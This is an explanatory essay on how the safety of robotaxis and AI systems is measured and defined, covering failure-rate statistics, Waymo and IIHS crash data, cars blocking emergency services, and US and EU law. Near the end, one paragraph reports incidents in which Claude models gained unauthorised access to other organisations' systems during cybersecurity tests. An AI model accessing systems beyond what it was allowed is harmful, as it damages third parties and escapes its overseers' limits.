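Engineers could test the No Entry warning system directly against Pai's limit of two failures in 10,000 taxi operations. If it completed 15,000 realistic operations without a failure, they could be fairly confident that it met the limit. Limits on deaths are much lower and require proportionally more testing. For the rarest harms, engineers cannot finish the testing before release.

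### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p would have to be for such a run to have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

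p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Demonstrating that a reactor protection system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random tests without a failure. Demonstrating aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure would take three billion hours without one. A fleet of 2,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 500 years to fly that many hours.

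Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish very low failure rates for software. They accepted that software is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification" and that it has a failure rate only because its environment supplies varying inputs. In their example, a flight system is allowed to fail in one in a billion ten-hour missions. If it failed at exactly that rate, testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

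They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after testers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight system's limit once 23 bugs had been removed. But each successive bug causes failures less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

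The conclusion has exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. A car that processes ten images a second receives inputs far too often to qualify. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

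### How many miles for a death rate

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

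Real fleets will have crashes, and a developer may want to show more than rough equality with people:

| What the miles should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human one, when it is really 20 per cent lower (with an 80 per cent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

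Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. However, the billions of miles in the last row are needed to detect a small difference. If a fleet's true death rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, 580 million miles of driving would lead to about 1.3 deaths, compared with about 6.3 for human drivers. Two deaths or fewer would be enough to show that the fleet's rate was lower, and the fleet would have about an 87 per cent chance of staying within that limit.

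### Waymo's 271 million miles

A large fleet can drive such distances, but only by carrying the public while it gathers the evidence. The robotaxi company Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

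Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The intervals below come from the crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
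| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the baseline, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. The improvement was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, of which there were 88, compared with an expected 169.

To build the baseline, Waymo took police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, and kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with human crashes would overstate Waymo's relative crash rate by almost a factor of two.

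People fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, where the baseline predicts about 58. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

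### What outsiders have found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). In Austin their rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

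The two comparisons give similar reductions in injury crashes, 81 and 82 per cent, but the underlying rates differ. Waymo's human baseline is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS one is 1.49. In San Francisco the baselines are 6.71 and 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and is not adjusted for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues also excluded Waymo's minor incidents, so Waymo's rate is lower too. The similar reductions from such different methods are reassuring, but the absolute rates plainly depend on the method.

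About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures this effect across several companies. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless-car crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. The share was 44 per cent for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure the severity of crashes rather than their frequency. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as injuries.

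Teoh and colleagues add that beating the human average does not make a car safe, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Professional drivers might be harder to beat. Miller (2026), in the newsletter Changing Lanes, quotes an Impact NYC report that found Waymo had a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, and calls the finding wrong. Based on Waymo's own count of three such crashes, the for-hire fleet would have to average more than 90 million miles per serious or fatal crash for the finding to hold. Ordinary drivers in Waymo's baseline average about 5 million.

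All of this depends on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily and other companies do not. IIHS president David Harkey warns in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Deaths

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile, but it does not yet cover deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

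Its record also includes deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour struck several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo. Such cases belong in the count even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong, because the human baseline also includes drivers who were not to blame.

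In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six in 271 million miles. At that rate, they would have one or none about 2 per cent of the time and two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so a single additional crash could decide whether the result passed the usual 5 per cent test. The result depends just as much on the baseline. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. If human drivers would average only three fatal crashes over the same distance on Waymo's routes, they would have one or none about 20 per cent of the time.

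When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, objected that the company was already suggesting it saved lives. He estimated Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show its cars were no worse than an average driver. The fleet has grown far faster than he assumed, and a few hundred million more miles could be enough to settle that question if the cars stayed the same.

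### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system, but a manufacturer may change its software many times while the miles accumulate. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that separate groups would be too small to analyse. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far, but it gives less information about the version now on the road. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

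Suppose a fleet drives 17 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026, and receives an update every month. If engineers ignored the miles driven before the latest update, a month without a death would bound the death rate at about 18 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the US average that Kalra and Paddock used. To claim a lower rate, they need a reason to think the earlier miles still count. Those miles probably remain valid after a change to the passenger welcome screen, but a retrained detection model might detect more people overall and still miss a kind of person that the old model detected.

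*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes research on using evidence from one version of software to assess the next. One method assumes that the new version is an improvement and works out what the earlier version's safe operation then shows about the new one. Another releases the software in stages, so few people are exposed at first and each stage without a failure justifies a larger one.

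### When the conditions change

A measured rate also depends on the mix of conditions in which the fleet drove. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. It combines this profile with tests of how often a model gives wrong answers to slightly altered versions of known inputs to estimate how often the model will misclassify an input in use.

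Without such a profile, a good overall record can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, and 1 per cent of those miles passed through roadworks. The upper bound on the death rate across all miles is 1 per 100 million miles. For the 3 million miles through roadworks, it is 100 per 100 million miles. If the company expands to roads with many more roadworks, the first figure no longer applies to its service.

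Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The regulator's decision concerned freeways, so it does not contradict the low crash rate on city streets.

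### Evidence that arrives before the harm

Because deaths are rare, engineers look for more common events that predict them, such as near misses. If one near miss in 10,000 led to a death, a limit of one death per 100 million miles would correspond to one near miss per 10,000 miles, which a small fleet could measure in weeks.

The share of injury crashes that are serious or fatal may differ from one kind of driver to another. In Waymo's human baseline, it was about 6 per cent. Applying that share to the roughly 183 injury crashes of Waymo's cars gives about ten serious or fatal crashes, but there were only three. The estimate therefore overstated the danger of Waymo's cars. The same method would understate the danger of a car that rarely has minor collisions but sometimes fails to see a person while travelling at speed.

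Engineers can also use conformance as evidence about harm by counting violations of requirements, such as passing a stopped school bus or failing to detect the same pedestrian in more than two of ten images. To validate either kind of indicator, researchers would have to record it for many software versions or cities and check that higher rates were followed by more injuries per mile. They would have to check again after developers started trying to improve the indicator, because those changes might increase other kinds of harm. For example, a car tuned to brake earlier might have fewer near misses with pedestrians but be rear-ended more often.

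The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad show that when logs record a monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even a cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, usually in a simulator.

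Simulation can also be used to study fatal crashes directly. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes a study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Researchers reconstructed the crashes and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because people caused these crashes, the study could not reveal new kinds of crash that only the software would cause.

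Simulation can show that a system is unsafe more easily than it can show that one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. A simulator that was wrong by a factor of ten would still have shown that it crashed far more often than they do. Showing that a system is safe requires a more accurate simulator. Developers can check a simulator's accuracy by using it to predict the rates of several kinds of crash before a release, then comparing those predictions with what happens on the road. A simulated test against a list of required behaviours, such as the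 14 competencies, is again a test of conformance, and it needs separate evidence that those behaviours reduce harm.

Evidence from development can also shorten the wait. Suppose an update either leaves a car's death rate at 0.2 per 100 million miles or, through an undiscovered fault, raises it to 10. If reviews and tests against the requirements justify 90 per cent confidence that there is no such fault, 10 million miles without a death reduce the chance of the fault from 10 to 4 per cent. Engineers who initially put the chance at 50 per cent would need about 30 million miles without a death to reduce it to 5 per cent. This resembles the possible-perfection argument for aircraft software, except that experience on the road can correct the initial confidence.

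Expert opinion is a weak source for the 90 per cent figure. A manufacturer could instead look at how often its past releases, approved on the same kind of evidence, turned out to be more dangerous than the ones they replaced. The rule of three applies here too, so to claim that this happens in fewer than 1 release in 100, the manufacturer would need about 300 comparable releases in which it never happened, and enough miles on each to know.

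## Which harms count, and who decides what is acceptable?

The comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers count crashes, but a car can also endanger people by standing still. In 2023, San Francisco firefighters began filing reports about robotaxis that stopped in front of fire engines, parked on hoses or drove into emergency scenes. They had filed 55 by August, and the local news site Mission Local (2023) published them. Koopman and Widen give a later count of 74.

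### Cars that stop in the way

In many of these cases, the car had apparently stopped because its software could not handle the situation, and stopping made a crash less likely. In June 2023, a driverless car blocked a fire engine inside its station. The firefighters reached a Waymo employee remotely, but the car took more than eight minutes to move. In July, a Cruise car stood where a ladder truck needed to park outside a burning, fully occupied apartment building. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides, reports almost 600 unexpected stops of all kinds, "likely a fraction of actual incidents". The companies did not disclose their own counts.

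A larger case followed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo said its staff responded slowly because so many cars had sent requests for remote help at once.

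In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and that officials saw no significant effect on patients' care.

Koopman and Widen note that nobody has definitively shown that any of the 74 San Francisco incidents hurt someone. If nobody was hurt and the cars stopped on purpose, were they unsafe?

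Under ISO 26262, harm from a car stopping as its designers intended probably does not count, because the car has not malfunctioned. But this reasoning does not cover all the reported incidents. One Cruise car ran over hoses outside a fire station, causing several thousand dollars' worth of damage. Another kept moving toward a crew fighting a fire until a firefighter smashed its window.

ISO 21448 fits these cases better. A car that can't recognise that it is blocking a fire engine has a performance insufficiency, and one whose designers never required it to make way has an insufficiency of specification. In a July letter to developers, the US road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) used the standard's vocabulary without citing it. It called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases.

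The lack of a confirmed injury is also weaker evidence than it sounds. By the rule of three, 74 incidents without an injury show only that the chance of injury per incident is probably below 4 per cent. This estimate also assumes that somebody would have noticed each injury, but it is hard to tell whether a patient got worse because the ambulance was late.

Stopping can be more dangerous than driving on. Suppose a robotaxi outside a fire station is unsure whether to continue. Driving on has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. If the car waits, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will delay a fire engine, and 1 in 100 such delays leads to an injury that the crew would have prevented. The risk from waiting is then 1 in 2,000, five times as high, but a developer who counts only crashes would leave out that risk and make the car wait.

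The cars therefore created a real risk of harm. Whether that risk was acceptable depends on what people compare it with.

### The case for counting total harm

One answer is to compare the total harm robotaxis do with the total harm human drivers would do in their place, a rule called positive risk balance. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) credits the rule to an ethics commission that the German transport ministry set up. In 2017, the commission held that a government should license automated driving only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If it does, the risks that technology can't remove may be acceptable.

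The rule gives every life equal weight and lets us count the deaths that waiting would cause. Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in some country, and automated cars would kill 10 per cent fewer. Switching completely would save 1,000 people a year. If the government waited five years for a better car, 5,000 more people would die. Koopman and Widen credit a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising the view that a 10 per cent improvement is enough.

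Positive risk balance also means weighing the harm from blocked fire engines against the injuries that automated driving prevents. Waymo's published rates imply about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars would have to have caused hundreds of injuries by getting in the way to cancel that benefit. The argument is weaker for deaths. A Brookings Institution researcher told The Texas Tribune that automated vehicles' fatality rate is "already much lower", but Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

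The public may want a larger margin. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were a hundred times lower.

Judging a total requires a suitable baseline. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a fleet on safe roads can have a lower death rate than the state average without driving well. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking to a car, which makes it much safer, and then a computer driver, which makes it somewhat less safe. The car may still be safer than the average vehicle, which is older and has no such braking, even though its owner would be safer with the computer driver switched off.

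Robotaxis can also fail together, because every car in a fleet may have the same weakness, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that a large power cut could affect hundreds of robotaxis at once and invalidate forecasts that assume independent failures. The San Francisco blackout affected more than 1,500, which would have been hard to predict from records of ordinary days.

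### Harm that moves from one group to another

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should do less harm than human drivers, but they deny that this is enough. Their main objection is that a total can fall while some people become worse off. These invented figures show how:

| People who die per billion miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 3.0 | 4.0 |
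| People whom emergency services reach too late | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 11.1 | 6.5 |

The robotaxis reduce deaths by 41 per cent and easily pass the test of positive risk balance. But deaths rise among pedestrians, who may never ride in a robotaxi, and among people waiting for an ambulance, whom a crash database would not include. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total risk falls.

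San Francisco may be an example of harm falling on one group. Of the 74 incidents, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district, but it is also one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency calls. To know whether its residents bore more than their share, researchers would have to compare the district's share of incidents with its share of emergency calls and robotaxi mileage.

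A rule that no group may be worse off would block a change that, in the table, saves 4.6 lives per billion miles. The result would also depend on how people define the groups. If a regulator tested 20 groups whose risk had not changed, on average one would appear significantly worse off by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. A more workable rule might protect a few groups chosen in advance, such as pedestrians, children and emergency workers, and require manufacturers to fix any increase in risk that they can fix at reasonable cost. This is close to Koopman and Widen's concern about patterns of loss that a better design could have avoided.

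Koopman and Widen also object that a human driver who has saved many lives is still liable for running a red light and killing someone, and they want the same rule for computer drivers. Events in Austin show why a count of total harm may not satisfy people. The Texas Tribune reported that the school district's police had issued Waymo 25 tickets since the previous August for passing stopped school buses. The cars had not hit any of the district's children, but an assistant police chief pointed out that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymos kept passing buses. The software was not the only cause of at least one of these violations, because a remote assistant had wrongly told the car that it could pass.

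### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose calling a system acceptable when a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints, rather than judging it by a single total. Stakeholders set these constraints, which limit risk or some other aspect of the system. Positive risk balance would usually be one constraint. Others could limit the risk to particular groups, or require a car to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, no matter how low the software estimates the collision risk to be.

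Koopman and Widen broaden the other definitions to match. Their definition of loss includes harm to society in general, such as blocking an ambulance, regardless of who is to blame. Risk covers patterns of losses as well as single events, and depends on how much the consequences matter to stakeholders. They also drop the usual restriction of safety to a given environment, so if a storm takes a car outside its operational design domain, the car still has to respond acceptably.

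This resembles functional correctness, since a system becomes acceptable by meeting a list of requirements, and such lists have gaps. Suppose that in 2022 nobody had thought to require robotaxis to keep clear of fire stations. A car that met every requirement would have counted as acceptable until the fire department complained and unacceptable afterwards, even though its behaviour had not changed.

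Most of the constraints, however, apply to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so a supplier could not satisfy them by testing a detection model. People other than the manufacturer also have a say in writing them. Koopman and Widen also include a limit on total risk, which can reveal a harm that nobody listed if it happens often enough and somebody records it. Their proposal is best understood as conformance to requirements that include a limit on harm itself.

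It gives less help when stakeholders disagree. Firefighters may want a robotaxi to move as soon as they wave at it, while its passengers may not want it to drive over hoses and broken glass to get away from a burning building. Koopman and Widen describe safety as an optimisation problem with several constraints, but such a problem may have no solution, and they don't say which stakeholder should then give way.

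Koopman has since made the same case more strongly. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman counts blocking fire trucks and passing stopped school buses as "real-world safety incidents", even when nobody is injured, and calls net statistical safety "too abstract". In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman concedes that robotaxis would be hard to hold back if they were already 100 times safer than human drivers. If they are only about as safe, with a lot of uncertainty, Koopman thinks society may reasonably refuse them, especially where the risk falls on vulnerable people.

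Some of these statements mix safety with public confidence. Koopman's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list in December 2025, includes behaviour that damages trust among its "risk hot-spots". A robotaxi that honks all night in a car park may well damage trust, but it hardly raises anyone's risk of injury. A city can have good reasons to forbid the honking without calling it unsafe.

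### How far the word has stretched

The same question arises across AI. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread to milder acts, including unintentional ones, and to new settings such as offices and the internet.

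Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety and find that it has been extended in AI to two new kinds of harm. The first is systemic injustice, such as a hiring model that rejects people because of their race. The British government's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The second is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and causes human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The definition has also been extended to less severe harms to mental wellbeing. Engineers always counted severe psychological injury, but researchers now also propose safety tests for whether a chatbot makes its users anxious or dependent.

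They name two main benefits of considering more kinds of harm. Developers are more likely to notice how the harms interact and what they give up by reducing one. Safety cases can also improve, because developers can no longer assume that everyone knows which harms they mean. Developers have to name the harms, explain why these matter for their system, and show for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

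Using "safety" broadly has led to disputes over what the field is for. Some researchers don't want to be associated with work on existential risk, and others object to including social justice. The term can also come to cover too much. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs too. A vague term can also help companies present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

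Fearnley and Habli ask researchers and policymakers to state which meaning they are using, but do not decide whether the change is good overall. Stating the meaning would prevent some confusion but would not settle who should do the extra work.

Their scheme helps sort out the dispute about robotaxis. A patient who dies because an ambulance came late has suffered the oldest kind of harm in the standards. The causal chain is longer than in a collision, but engineers can count the death without changing what harm means. A complaint that robotaxi companies tested immature cars in a poor district concerns fairness, and it would stand even if nobody was injured. Including it in safety does extend the concept to a different kind of harm.

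### Meeting a standard and being safe in law

Lawmakers have had to choose among these meanings, and they have chosen differently in three bodies of law. In all three, meeting a technical standard does not completely settle whether a product is safe.

| Law | What safety requires | Who judges | What meeting the technical rules achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | Passing specific tests, and having no defect that poses an unreasonable risk | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | The manufacturer may sell the car, but may still have to recall it |
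| EU Product Liability Directive | The safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires | A court, after someone has suffered damage | It helps the manufacturer's case but does not decide it |
| EU AI Act | Acceptable remaining risk, with appropriate accuracy and robustness | The provider or an outside assessor, then a public authority | The law presumes that the system complies, but an authority can still demand changes |

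**United States.** The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set repeatable tests for particular features, such as brakes and tyre-pressure warnings. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and no regulator approves a model before it goes on sale. A car that passes every test can still have a safety defect, and the manufacturer must then recall it. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA normally looks for a specific dangerous behaviour or design fault and has not historically weighed a vehicle's total harm against that of human drivers. A low crash rate therefore does not guarantee that a vehicle will avoid a recall. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) describes the absence of unreasonable risk as "not dangerous enough to be recalled" and compares it to food that is merely not poisonous.

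Waymo's latest recalls show how little the tests cover. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company filed two in November. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The other was filed because some cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals at junctions where people direct traffic. No federal standard tests whether a car obeys such signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the company's whole driverless fleet, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes.

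Blocking an ambulance fits less easily into this system. The federal statute defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. Somebody who dies at home waiting for an ambulance has not been in a traffic accident. In its letter, NHTSA nevertheless called a car that can't interact safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public" and threatened enforcement. A week later, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the problem and that it was unclear how the agency would penalise companies.

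NHTSA is changing its rules. On 3 June it published 14 final rules that remove obsolete text from the standards and related regulations, according to the law firm Covington (2026). NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists further proposals from March to June. One would exempt automated cars without manual controls from the requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosters, which exist so that a driver can see out. These changes remove obstacles to selling such cars, but they add no test of how well the software drives.

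NHTSA announced in March that it had started work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, these must be practicable and objective, which will push the agency towards measurable behaviour. For example, a rule might require a car to leave the lane within 20 seconds when a fire engine with flashing lights comes within 50 metres. A car could pass that test and still obstruct firefighters by parking on a hose. A global regulation adopted in June with US support instead requires manufacturers to submit a safety case and monitor their cars after release.

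Under US exemption rules, a manufacturer may ask to sell a car that fails a standard if complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as ordinary ones. People who sue after an accident can also argue that a car was unsafe even though it met the standards, because under the federal statute, compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

The EU's product liability directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect rather than what the particular victim hoped for. They also take into account how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after it is sold, and whether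 a regulator has recalled it.

Technical rules help victims more than manufacturers here. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. If it meets the requirements, the victim can still argue that people were entitled to expect more. Compliance with the law is a defence only if that compliance caused the defect. A robotaxi company whose car blocked an ambulance could not defend itself simply by showing that the software met the company's own specification.

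The directive also limits which harms count. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself create liability under the directive. Lawmakers have therefore accepted part of the downward extension of harm that Fearnley and Habli describe and left the sideways extension to other laws.

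The 2024 EU AI Act further widens the kinds of harm covered by protecting fundamental rights alongside health and safety. Fearnley and Habli cite its ban on certain manipulative systems as evidence that less severe harms are also being included. They quote a version that mentions "physical or psychological harm", whereas the final text requires "significant harm".

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act covers risk and correctness in separate articles. Article 9 requires providers to manage foreseeable risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider has to satisfy both articles, so an accurate model with an unacceptable remaining risk does not comply. The Act does not set a number for acceptable risk, so the company that wants to sell the system is the first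 to judge what is acceptable.

These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duties mostly do not cover cars, because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws. Lawmakers are supposed to add the Act's requirements to those laws later.

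Providers that follow the official European standards for the EU AI Act are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. But under Article 82, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act and still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to deal with the risk.

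## Which definition fits general-purpose models?

The braking car and the No Entry warning system each have one job and a known setting. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to respond to whatever text it receives, has no single job or known setting. One customer may use it to draft letters while another lets it control a computer. Both definitions are therefore hard to apply, because functional correctness requires a specification and safety requires a setting in which to look for harm.

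### No single task and no fixed setting

Suppose someone asks a model for an email that looks as if it came from a bank and asks the reader to confirm a password, and the model writes a convincing one. If the bank's own security staff requested it to train employees to recognise fraud, nobody is harmed. If a fraudster requested it, the email may help them steal money from someone's account. The request is the closest thing this output has to a specification, and the model met it in both cases. The developer could forbid the model to help with fraud, but the two requests may be identical, so no rule based only on the request could separate them.

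A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may not know what setting it will be used in, so the developer can't give a single figure for the model's risk. Suppose a model summarises patients' notes and leaves an allergy out of 1 summary in 1,000. In a clinic where doctors also read the full notes and catch 99 of every 100 omissions, 1 summary in 100,000 leaves a doctor unaware of an allergy. In a clinic where nobody opens the notes, the figure is 1 in 1,000. On a course where students practise with invented patients, the omission can't hurt anyone.

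A setting can also differ from what everyone believes it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. If the simulation had been isolated as described, the same actions would have affected nobody outside the test. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

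### Khlaaf's distinction

AI developers often respond to concerns about harm by working on alignment, which means making a system act on human intentions and values. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that this confuses system requirements with safety, which engineers keep separate. A system requirement describes functions that will satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Human values are such intents and needs, so "the model acts in line with human values" is a requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system can do to people, the environment or assets, including harm it does while meeting its requirements.

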